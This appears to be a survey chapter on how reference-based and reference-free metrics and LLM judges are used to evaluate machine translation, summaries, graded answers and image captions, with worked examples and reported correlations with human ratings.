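*Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) tested metrics on 12,768 human ratings in 11 language pairs, from English, French or Portuguese into languages such as Hausa, Wolof and Emakhuwa. Raters compared each translation with its source, marked the errors and scored its adequacy. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between metric and human scores for single translations.

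| Metric | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.506 | – |
| MetricX-25 | 0.490 | 0.427 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi | 0.363 | 0.244 |
| Polycand-2 | – | 0.132 |

References helped more here than in the main test, and chrF, which uses no knowledge of any language, beat every metric submitted by WMT participants. Polycand-2 did better than CometKiwi in the main test but worse here. The two sentinels scored only 0.07 and 0.10, so fluency and the difficulty of the sources explain little of these correlations.

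More training on the languages made a larger difference than a reference did. AfriCOMET-1.1 has the same architecture as COMET-22 but starts from a language model with more training on African languages, and it reached 0.552. Adding ratings of translations into these particular languages raised this to 0.630. These are averages, and results varied widely between language pairs. Across all metrics, the mean correlation was 0.49 for Portuguese to Nyanja and 0.15 for Portuguese to Emakhuwa. The test also left out the strongest general-purpose models, so it does not show how well a current model would do as a judge.

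The 2026 test added several very small languages, including Northern Sámi, Ladin and Ligurian. Garland and Berger had no human ratings for Northern Sámi and did not speak it, so they took 2,000 segments, treated half as correct and damaged the rest with missing words, inserted source text and wrong punctuation. They acknowledge that this is nowhere near a real test. A judge can detect missing words or untranslated English even if it cannot assess whether the remaining Sámi is right. They could not tell whether newer models were better at such languages, so they submitted one version that used a newer model for all three and one that did not.

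FACET's rankings for Ladin are another reason for caution. GPT OSS 120B, an open model with an average rank of 18 across all language pairs, ranked first in Ladin, while the human translation ranked fifteenth. The model may translate Ladin well, but it is at least as likely that the judge could not distinguish good Ladin from bad. Only readers of Ladin can settle this, and their scores on even a few dozen segments would show whether the ranking can be trusted.

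## Scoring summaries with and without reference summaries

A translation should keep everything in its source, but a summary has to leave most of it out. People disagree about what to keep, and a single reference summary shows only what one writer chose. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a contract, where the buyer and the seller may care about different details, and argues that a document has far more acceptable summaries than a text has acceptable translations.

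Suppose the source is a short news item: "The council approved a £2 million bridge repair on Monday. Work will start in March, and buses can keep using the bridge." The candidate summary is "The council approved a £2 million bridge repair on Monday. Work will start in March and finish by June." It reads well, but nothing in the source supports the June date.

The reference might be "Buses can keep using the bridge during a £2 million repair that starts in March." It mentions neither June nor Monday, though Monday is correct. A claim's absence from the reference is therefore not evidence that the claim is unsupported, so an evaluator has to check the source. Even a supported claim may be false, because the source may be wrong.

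An evaluator can't tell from the source alone whether the candidate should have mentioned the buses. A bus passenger would want to know about them, while a taxpayer might care more about the cost. To judge what a summary includes and omits, an evaluator needs either a reference or a statement of who the summary is for and what they need from it.

### QuestEval

QuestEval is a reference-free metric that generates questions from both the source and the summary. It picks out names and nouns as answers, and a language model writes a question for each. Another model answers the questions or marks them as unanswerable. QuestEval discards any question that this model answers incorrectly when given the text the question came from.

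Questions from the summary measure support. The model answers each one from the source, and QuestEval calculates the word overlap (F1) between that answer and the summary's own. The average is the precision. Questions from the source measure content selection. The model tries to answer them from the summary, and each question has a weight, W, for its importance:

recall = sum of W × (1 − p) / sum of W

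Here p is the probability that the summary does not answer the question. The table applies the method to the bridge example, with invented weights for two readers and p always set to 0 or 1 for simplicity.

| Question | Answer in summary | Answer in source | Taxpayer's weight | Passenger's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much will the repair cost? | £2 million | £2 million | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| When did the council approve it? | Monday | Monday | 0.4 | 0.1 |
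| When will work start? | March | March | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| When will work finish? | June | None | – | – |
| Which vehicles can use the bridge? | None | Buses | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Three of the summary's four answers match the source, so precision is 0.75 for both readers. Recall is 1.8 / 2.0 = 0.90 for the taxpayer and 1.1 / 2.0 = 0.55 for the passenger.

Recall gives credit for any answer, even a wrong one. If the summary wrongly said that work would start in April, recall would stay the same but precision would fall. Scialom and colleagues designed recall this way because scoring by word overlap would give no credit to a correct answer worded differently, such as an abbreviation.

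The final score is 2PR / (P + R), which comes to 0.63 for the passenger. A summary with no unsupported claims and a recall of 0.46 would also score 0.63, so an evaluator who cares about false statements should look at precision separately.

QuestEval weights questions by importance, using a model trained on CNN/DailyMail, a large collection of news articles with human-written summaries. In training, a question counted as important if the human-written summary contained its answer. QuestEval needs no reference to score a new summary, but its weights still reflect what news editors chose to include, so they may not suit a contract or a medical record.

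*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (2020) introduced the reference-based counterpart, QAEval, which generates questions from the reference and answers them from the candidate. In the bridge example, it would penalise the candidate for omitting the buses but would generate no question about June.

### Entailment checks and LLM fact-checkers

An entailment model predicts whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The news item neither implies nor contradicts "Work will finish by June", so a fact-checker has to treat "neither" as a failure too. SummaC, a widely used metric of this kind, compares summary sentences with source sentences and combines the results.

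The candidate's second sentence is half right, because work does start in March. One score for the whole sentence would not show which half is the problem. Splitting it into "Work will start in March" and "Work will finish by June" would isolate the unsupported claim.

Ito and colleagues warn that models trained on standard entailment datasets do not transfer directly to summaries, partly because the texts differ so much. AlignScore is also trained on question answering and summarisation data. MiniCheck is a smaller model trained to classify whether a source supports a sentence. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe it as nearly as good as GPT-4 and much cheaper. They used a version based on a 7-billion-parameter language model, which can process about 32,000 tokens at once.

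A general-purpose LLM can do the same job if prompted with the source and a single claim. Asking it to quote the supporting passage makes the verdict easier for a person to check. For the June claim, it should find no passage to quote.

### SummEval and REALSumm

Two collections of human ratings, both based on CNN/DailyMail, have shaped most of what researchers know about summary metrics. For SummEval, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had three experts and five crowdworkers rate summaries that 16 systems wrote of 100 articles. The raters saw the article and scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency (whether the article supports the summary) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content).

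The crowdworkers' scores barely correlated with the experts'. The experts also agreed poorly with one another at first. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, was 0.41. It rose to 0.71 after they reviewed their largest disagreements, but they could see one another's scores during the review. They still disagreed most about relevance and coherence.

Scialom and colleagues tested metrics against the expert ratings of single summaries. The table gives Pearson correlations.

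| Metric | References | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 11 | 0.181 | 0.356 |
| ROUGE-1 | 1 | 0.110 | 0.189 |
| BERTScore | 11 | 0.203 | 0.319 |
| BERTScore | 1 | 0.087 | 0.179 |
| QuestEval | 0 | 0.420 | 0.392 |
| QuestEval, precision only | 0 | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0 | 0.305 | 0.376 |

QuestEval leads by a wide margin on consistency, where precision alone does best. On relevance, ROUGE-1 comes close to QuestEval when it has 11 references, but its correlation falls by almost half with only one. References therefore help judge content selection, but a single reference is rarely enough.

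The consistency results warrant some caution because many of the systems copied heavily from the articles. Fabbri and colleagues found that the average length of the copied passages correlated with consistency at a system-level tau of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for ROUGE-1, so a metric could do well on SummEval by detecting copying. Scialom and colleagues also tested 239 summaries from a system that reworded its sources more. On these, QuestEval's correlation with consistency fell to 0.29, still above ROUGE-1's 0.13.

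REALSumm, which Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, covers 25 systems and 100 articles. The researchers split each reference summary into short facts, and crowdworkers marked which of these facts each candidate summary contained. One reference, for a football report, yielded 13 facts. The candidate contained seven, including the match score and day, but left out that Bayern Munich had reached the semi-finals. It therefore received 7/13, or 0.54. The candidate also named the stadium, but this earned no credit because the reference did not mention it, and an invented detail would not have lowered the candidate's score.

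*Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation* (2021) reports that ROUGE-1's Pearson correlation with the REALSumm scores was 0.82 for systems and 0.53 for single summaries. These figures are evidence that ROUGE-1 can estimate how much of a reference a candidate covers, but not that it can detect unsupported claims or that the reference includes the right content.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022) compared human ratings of summaries made with and without a reference summary. Crowdworkers rated 12 systems' summaries of 100 articles, in one task for how well each summary covered the article's important content and in another for how closely it matched the reference. The systems' average ratings on the two tasks had a Pearson correlation of −0.25. With 12 systems, this is not clearly different from zero, but ratings that are supposed to measure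 the same quality should agree strongly.

ROUGE-1's correlation (tau) was 0.84 with ratings based on the reference summary and −0.21 with ratings based on the article. So a summary metric's correlation with ratings is hard to interpret without knowing which text the raters used.

The ratings based on the article correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who saw only the summary, and at 0.88 with summary length. The article therefore seems to have had little influence on how people ranked the systems. A preference for longer summaries may still be reasonable, since they can include more of the important content.

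ROUGE-1 is also unreliable for comparing systems with similar scores. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, found that recent papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ROUGE-1 had almost no correlation with human judgment. Estimates of how well metrics correlate with human judgment were also very uncertain. For ROUGE-2 on SummEval, the 95% confidence interval for tau ran from −0.09 to 0.84.

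### Weak reference summaries

The standard news datasets reuse published text as reference summaries, though nobody wrote that text for evaluation. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet points published with each article. XSum uses the bold opening of each BBC article and removes it from the source, so any detail that appeared only in the opening has no support in the remaining text.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers gave XSum's reference summaries an average faithfulness of 0.37 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for summaries from a GPT-3 model trained to follow instructions. ROUGE-L agreed better with the faithfulness ratings on CNN/DailyMail, where the references scored 0.84. Its system-level Kendall's tau correlation with those ratings was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail and −0.27 on XSum.

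They then paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each collection. When they recalculated ROUGE-L on XSum with these summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness became clearly positive, so bad references had caused much of the earlier failure.

Better references did not make people agree on which summaries were best. Raters preferred the freelancers' summaries and the GPT-3 model's about equally often, but agreement between raters was low (alpha = 0.07). Individual raters had stable preferences that differed from person to person.

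Weak references also complicate a criticism of QuestEval. Deutsch and colleagues found that it scored nearly all the systems in SummEval and REALSumm above the reference summaries, and interpreted this as a bias against human-written summaries. But SummEval's experts also gave the references low scores, averaging 3.77 on relevance, compared with 4.14 for copying the first three sentences of the article. QuestEval's ranking was partly right, although the experts rated seven systems below the references on relevance.

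Some researchers now replace the original references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) used summaries written by LLMs, citing evidence that people often prefer them to summaries written by freelancers. This can remove unsupported claims and clumsy writing, but each new reference still reflects only one choice of what to include, and scores based on it may favour systems similar to the model that wrote it.

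### Current judges and long documents

Recent research has concentrated on LLM judges, which can use the source to score support and relevance separately. Much of this research still relies on SummEval. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares 17 open models with SummEval's raters, and *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the same 1,600 summaries to study how the numbering of a five-point scale affects judges. These summaries come from systems released between 2017 and 2019, so high agreement on them is weak evidence that a judge can find the rarer and subtler errors of current systems.

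Judges may also favour their own summaries. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that this preference was stronger when the summaries shared fewer words with human-written ones. If a judge gives a high score to a summary that overlaps little with the reference, the summary may contain a different but reasonable selection of content, or the judge may be favouring its own style. A person needs to read some of these cases to find out which.

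*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested metrics and LLM judges on seven datasets, including scientific papers, government reports and patents. On patents, one judge's coverage scores had a tau of 1.0 with human ratings, but the dataset has only six systems. On the long papers and reports, the judges' accuracy scores barely correlated with human ratings, though these two datasets have only 17 documents each. SummaC's correlation with human ratings was 0.70 on the papers but close to zero on patents. The judges had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, and current models that are much larger may do better.

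Some fact-checking models can read only a short passage, so they can't compare a summary with a long document all at once. Mujahid and colleagues used a common solution, which compares embeddings to find the source sentences most similar to each summary sentence, then adds the sentences around them. The checker scores the summary sentence against each of these passages and keeps the highest score. The summary's score is the average over all its sentences. A correct claim that combines facts from two distant chapters may get a low score because neither passage supports it alone.

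The amount of surrounding text can change a checker's score considerably. On summaries of court judgments, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 with no surrounding sentences to 0.64 with two on each side, while one version of SummaC rose only from 0.33 to 0.34. Scores from different retrieval settings are therefore not comparable, even for the same checker.

Mujahid and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite summaries in seven ways that should not introduce errors, such as paraphrasing them or replacing a statement with an equivalent negative one. MiniCheck's scores changed least overall, but it performed poorly on the negative versions, especially in legal texts. AlignScore's scores fell sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or shortened. Shortening a summary and adding a sentence from the source are less convincing tests, because either can legitimately change how well the source supports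 the summary on average.

These tests measured only whether scores stayed stable, and a checker that gives stable scores can still be wrong. Mujahid and colleagues did not compare the scores with human judgments, which are scarce for long summaries. Until more human judgments are available, an evaluator should have people check a sample of claims against the full document, including some claims that draw on several passages. To find omissions, these people can list the facts the intended reader needs before reading the summary themselves.

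## Grading answers with a language model, with and without a reference answer

A judge can check a summary against its source, but a question rarely contains the material needed to check an answer. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, give an example from accounting. Abigail leases some telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each year. What should the accounts for 2023 show? The rules for low-value leases allow Abigail to spread the total cost evenly, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023:

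expense = (3,000 + 9,000 + 9,000) / 2 × 9/12 = $7,875

Abigail has paid only $3,000 so far, so the accounts also record $4,875 as owed.

### Ways to set up a judge

In *single grading*, the prompt contains the question and one answer, and the judge returns a score or a verdict such as "correct". In *pairwise comparison*, the judge receives two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) note in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that pairwise comparison can reveal small differences that separate scores miss, but that the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of systems. Ten systems, for example, form 45 pairs.

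Either set-up can include a reference, which makes it *reference-guided*. In the lease example, the evaluator would add the worked solution to the prompt and ask the judge whether the answer agrees with it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this mainly for factual tasks on which the judge's knowledge may be unreliable.

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria. A rubric for the lease might require an answer to spread the cost evenly, charge nine months, reach $7,875 and record $4,875 as owed. This rubric is the reference answer split into criteria. A general rubric that asks for "an accurate and clear answer" contains none of the reference answer, so the judge still has to work out the right figure. Grading with a rubric is therefore reference-free only if the rubric could be written without knowing the answer.

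### Solving and comparing

Suppose a candidate divides $21,000 by two and reports an expense of $10,500 for 2023. The division is right and the explanation may read well, but the expense covers a full year instead of nine months. To reject the answer without a reference, the judge has to apply the accounting rule from the correct start date. If it makes the same mistake as the candidate, it will accept the answer. With a reference, it only has to compare $10,500 with the correct answer of $7,875.

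Comparing an answer with the reference still takes some understanding. Another candidate might charge $875 a month for nine months, which gives $7,875 by a different method and deserves full marks. A third might report $7,875 but list the $4,875 as paid in advance. A judge that checks only the main figure would wrongly pass it.

Zheng and colleagues saw this problem when GPT-4 graded mathematics. They gave it pairs of answers to ten questions, each pair in both orders, and counted how often it accepted a wrong answer. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt, in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the question before grading, and in 3 with a reference answer.

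GPT-4 wrote that reference itself, in a separate prompt that did not include the candidates. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but with the candidates in the prompt it often repeated their mistakes. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from solving the problem before seeing the candidates. With only twenty cases, the difference between 6 failures and 3 could be due to chance, but the fall from 14 to 3 probably is not.

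This remedy works only if the judge can solve the problem. Krumdick and colleagues tested what happens when it can't. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 160 business and finance questions and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. Three annotators graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% that received no clear verdict. Five of the models served as judges.

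The results use *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects the agreement between two graders for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The table gives kappa for pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

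| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Correct | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correct | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | Wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

A judge's own answer helped as a reference only when it was correct. Human references helped in every case, most of all on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. Answers to those questions may also be harder for anyone to grade, but that cannot be the main cause of the gap between them and the questions the judge answered correctly, because a reference closed most of it.

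The design probably makes the human references look better than they are, because the annotators saw the same references as the judge and were advised to trust them in general. Judge and annotator may therefore agree in some cases because both followed the same reference, even if a different answer deserved credit. The finance questions were written to have unambiguous answers, which limits this effect.

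Whether a reference was correct mattered more than whether a person had written it. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answers and 0.69 with human ones. Having an expert check a machine-written answer may therefore be a reasonable substitute for writing one, which took about an hour per question in this project.

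Some researchers hope to do without references by using a few human verdicts to correct the biases in many model verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the judge model is no more accurate than the model under test, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

### Results with a 2026 judge

Newer judges can solve more questions, but some answers still can't be checked from the text alone. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Some are about one cell's efficiency, while others are about medians, counts or trends across hundreds of papers. A program calculated the correct answers from a database of 45,441 devices. Six systems, all built on the open model Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which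 20.4% were correct.

Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, graded all of them under three conditions.

| What the judge received besides question and answer | Kappa | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| The system's retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| The reference and a tolerance rule | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |

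Without a reference, Opus gave the right verdict 84.9% of the time, but marking every answer wrong would have achieved 79.6%. Opus called 23.0% of the answers correct, so the agreement expected by chance was 0.230 × 0.204 + 0.770 × 0.796, or 0.66. Kappa is therefore (0.849 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.56.

The near-perfect result with the reference is unsurprising, because the same key defined which answers were correct and the judge mostly had to check whether a number fell within the permitted range. The drop without the key is more informative. Retrieved passages hardly helped, because there were at most eight of them, too few to establish a median over hundreds of papers. These questions are unusually hard to grade without a reference, but the problem also appeared on questions about a single paper, where Opus accepted 35% of wrong answers without a reference and 30% with the retrieved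 passages.

Opus rejected a third of the correct answers, but it also accepted enough wrong ones that the reported accuracy of 20.8% is almost exactly right. These errors did not cancel out for one system, which could query the database directly. Without a reference, Opus accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6% to 11% for the systems that retrieved text. It put that system's accuracy at 66.4%, when the true figure was 52.6%. The overall accuracy a judge reports can therefore look right even when the judge favours one system over another.

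Small judges made a more damaging mistake. Without a reference, Qwen3-14B gave the top rank to the system that answered without retrieval, although only 4.2% of that system's answers were correct. Qwen3-14B had also generated those answers, so it may have judged them using the same associations that produced them. With the reference, its kappa rose from 0.087 to 0.673, though it still accepted 10.3% of wrong answers.

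Matching ordinary answers to a reference is easier. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three experts had each compared with an accepted answer. Half of the models reached the benchmark's top tier by agreeing with the experts about as consistently as the experts agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.801), or more so. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.812, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, scored 0.790. A team that has good references may not need the largest judge available.

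### Open-ended answers

A reference for the lease states the right answer, but a reference for "write a travel blog post" is only one of many good posts. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether references still help on tasks like the blog post. Eleven open models acted as judges, choosing the better output in each pair from five datasets that covered instructions, conversation and summaries. GPT-4o, which was stronger than any of the judges, wrote most of the references. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the output people preferred.

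| Prompt | Reference | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Choose directly (LLMBar-Base) | No | 72.3% |
| Explain, then choose (CoT) | No | 71.2% |
| The researchers' own reference-free prompt | No | 73.7% |
| Reference added with little guidance (LLMBar-Ref) | Yes | 74.0% |
| Choose the output closer to the reference (RefMatch) | Yes | 77.7% |
| Follow the instruction, using the reference as a guide (RefEval) | Yes | 79.1% |

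Adding a reference did little to improve accuracy until the prompt included instructions for using it. In RefEval, the judge is instructed to check facts against the reference and consider how the reference meets the request. RefEval scored 5.4 points higher than the researchers' own reference-free prompt, which is the fairest comparison. The gain varied by dataset. On LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of instruction-following examples, accuracy rose from 67.8% to 74.9%. On MT-Bench, RefEval scored 76.7%, while an older reference-free prompt scored 76.5%.

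References also raised the average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is weak evidence by itself, because agreement would also rise if the judges all favoured GPT-4o's style. But accuracy against human preferences rose too, which a shared style preference is not enough to explain. The experiment mostly used references from a stronger model to help weaker judges, and a team evaluating the strongest models has no stronger model to supply them. However, Shi and colleagues found that human-written references could improve even GPT-4o as a judge.

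A reference can also make a judge's grading worse. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured this on two tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag. A score of 0.5 is chance.

| What the judge received | Questions with one correct answer | News summaries |
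|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.645 | 0.565 |
| Source | 0.852 | 0.769 |
| Reference | 0.919 | 0.552 |
| Source and reference | about 0.90 | 0.618 |

On the questions, the reference helped the judge more than the passage containing the answer did, partly because a correct answer repeats the reference and is easy to recognise. The judge also caught 88.2% of the wrong answers with the reference, compared with 85.0% with the passage.

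On the summaries, giving the judge a correct reference along with the article raised the share of sound sentences it flagged as errors from 31% to 70%, probably because the reference, like the one for the bridge repair, leaves out some true statements. The evidence comes from one judge and one dataset for each task, and the question-answering test was exploratory, but the contrast in results fits the difference between the tasks.

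*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, gives its judges a model solution but tells them to credit legally sound departures from it. This protects good alternative arguments, but the judge still needs to understand the law to recognise them. For each case, *GPBam* includes three controls: the model solution itself, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge is unfit to grade the essays if it does not score the model solution well above the other two.

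### What a rubric can supply

A specific rubric can avoid the problem of having a single reference answer. For a reply to a customer's complaint, the rubric might require an apology, the date of the refund and no more than 150 words, and many different replies would meet those criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that health researchers now use language models as judges in this way, with criteria written by experts.

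Grading criteria define what counts as an error, but they don't always include the facts a judge needs to find one. Kumar and colleagues measured the effects of supplying criteria and facts separately, using 166 answers that language models had written from retrieved passages. Stating the criteria removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per sound answer. Supplying the passages accounted for the entire 32-percentage-point increase in the share of errors found. They did this analysis after their original prediction had failed, so the result needs to be replicated.

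In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded a university policy assistant's replies from 0 to 2. It was given the same rubric as the human raters, along with three sample gradings and the policy text that the assistant had retrieved. The judge and the raters gave similar average scores for whether that text supported the reply, at 1.67 and 1.63, with a kappa of 0.40. For correctness, the judge's average was 1.44 and the raters' was 1.24, with a kappa of only 0.14. The retrieved text may be incomplete or irrelevant, so a reply can match it and still be wrong.

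A reference may add little when the criteria are detailed. *L2-Bench* (2026) compared model judges with people, criterion by criterion, on 48 language-teaching tasks. A prompt with a reference did as well as or better than a plain prompt, and the best judge using it reached a kappa of 0.746 for agreement with people. A second prompt, which included a reference and also asked for step-by-step reasoning, did worse than the plain prompt.

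### Wrong references and ignored references

Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 references GPT-4 had written for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench contained a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. To measure the effect of such errors, they edited correct references so that they led to a wrong final answer. The judges' average kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference. A reference from an unrelated question did not cause such a drop (kappa was 0.50), probably because it was obviously irrelevant.

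The judges did not always follow the altered references. Most of the exceptions were plain mistakes, such as treating an answer as a match when it was not. But sometimes a judge identified the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly.

That behaviour is welcome when the reference is wrong, but a fault when the judge is out of date. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, studied it by replacing correct references with other names or terms. They told 13 judges to grade only by the given reference. If the new reference named Lando Norris, an answer naming Norris should pass and the originally correct answer should fail. The table gives the judges' accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, when the replacement was a random term of the same type.

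| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting answers that matched the new reference. The drop in accuracy almost disappeared when the replacement reference agreed with the judge's own answer, so the judges could follow the instructions when these didn't conflict with what they had learned in training. Random replacements are an extreme test because some are absurd, but GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ still fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones.

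Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models do not solve the problem and that current judges share a fundamental limitation. Their own results do not support so general a claim. GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and reasoning removed most of Qwen3-30B's drop. But a judge that follows references this closely will also reproduce their mistakes, so references need at least as much checking as before. An evaluator can ask the judge for two outputs, a verdict based strictly on the reference and a note if the reference looks wrong, and have a person review the notes.

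### Self-preference, length and order

Judges can favour their own answers, as they can their own summaries. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, models accepted more wrong answers from themselves than from other models. The gap was largest when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one. A human reference reduced errors and narrowed the gap but did not close it. References written by the judge, even verified ones, may therefore reintroduce some of the bias. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites later work that links the preference to familiar-looking text as well as to the judge's own model family, so choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid it.

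There is less evidence that references reduce the bias towards long answers. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 answers, each containing a list, by adding a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. A reference should help in principle, because it shows how much the question requires. RefEval improved accuracy, but its prompt also encourages brief answers and discourages content beyond the reference, so the result does not isolate the reference's effect on length bias. A long reference might even encourage long answers.

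A reference does not obviously protect against *position bias*, the tendency to prefer an answer because it comes first or second. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and an early Claude model 23.8% of the time. Krumdick and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders, with or without a reference, and counted a changed verdict as a tie.

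## Scoring image captions with CLIP

A photograph usually contains most of what a reader needs to check its caption, so a program that can compare the two directly doesn't need reference captions. The best-known program of this kind is CLIPScore, which uses CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021.

### How CLIP learns to match images and texts

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, each paired with the text that accompanied it. Hessel and colleagues report that the pairs came from 500,000 search queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query. CLIP has separate networks for images and text. In the version that CLIPScore normally uses, the image network divides a 224 × 224 pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid and turns it into an embedding of 512 numbers. The text network turns a text into an embedding of the same length.

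During training, CLIP receives a batch of matched pairs and calculates the cosine similarity between every image and every text. From these it estimates how likely each text is to belong to a given image, v. For the right text, c₁, the probability is:

p = e^(s × cos(v, c₁)) / (e^(s × cos(v, c₁)) + … + e^(s × cos(v, c_N)))

Here N is the number of texts in the batch and s is a scaling factor. Suppose a photo of a cat on a suitcase has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, 0.28 with a caption about a dog on a sofa and 0.15 with one about a harbour. If s is 100, p is about 0.88. Training adjusts both networks to bring p closer to 1, which raises the cosines of matched pairs and lowers those of mismatched ones. Training applies the same calculation to each text, comparing it with all the images in the batch.

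CLIP is trained to score an image's own text above the other texts in the batch, without any human ratings of caption quality. A random batch rarely contains two captions with the same words in a different order or the same objects in different numbers, so CLIP can usually identify the right text from the words that name things. This probably explains why it handles word order and counting so badly.

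### CLIPScore and RefCLIPScore

CLIPScore multiplies the cosine similarity of the image and the caption by 2.5 and replaces any negative value with zero:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(image, caption), 0)

A cosine of 0.30 therefore gives a score of 0.75, which does not mean that the caption is 75% correct. Hessel and colleagues never saw a negative cosine and rarely saw one above about 0.4, so they chose a multiplier of 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. The multiplier does not change the ranking of captions. It suits only this version of CLIP, so scores from different versions are not comparable.

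The standard program puts the words "A photo depicts" before each caption, which slightly improved the scores' agreement with human judgments. A captioning system's score is the average of its captions' scores. Hessel and colleagues could score about 4,000 captions a minute on one consumer graphics card.

RefCLIPScore adds references. CLIP's text network turns the candidate and each reference into embeddings, and the program keeps the highest cosine between them, r. The final score is the harmonic mean of r and CLIPScore:

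RefCLIPScore = 2 × CLIPScore × r / (CLIPScore + r)

If CLIPScore is 0.75 and r is 0.80, their harmonic mean is 1.2 / 1.55, or 0.774. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a caption has to match both the image and a reference to score well. With a CLIPScore of 0.40 and the same r, the harmonic mean would be 0.53, while the ordinary average would be 0.60.

### CIDEr and SPICE

The reference-based metrics that researchers most often compare with CLIPScore are CIDEr and SPICE. CIDEr reduces words to their stems and counts runs of one to four words. It gives more weight to runs that are rare in the captions of other images, so "suitcase" counts for more than "on a". The score is based on the cosine similarity between the candidate caption's weighted counts and each reference's.

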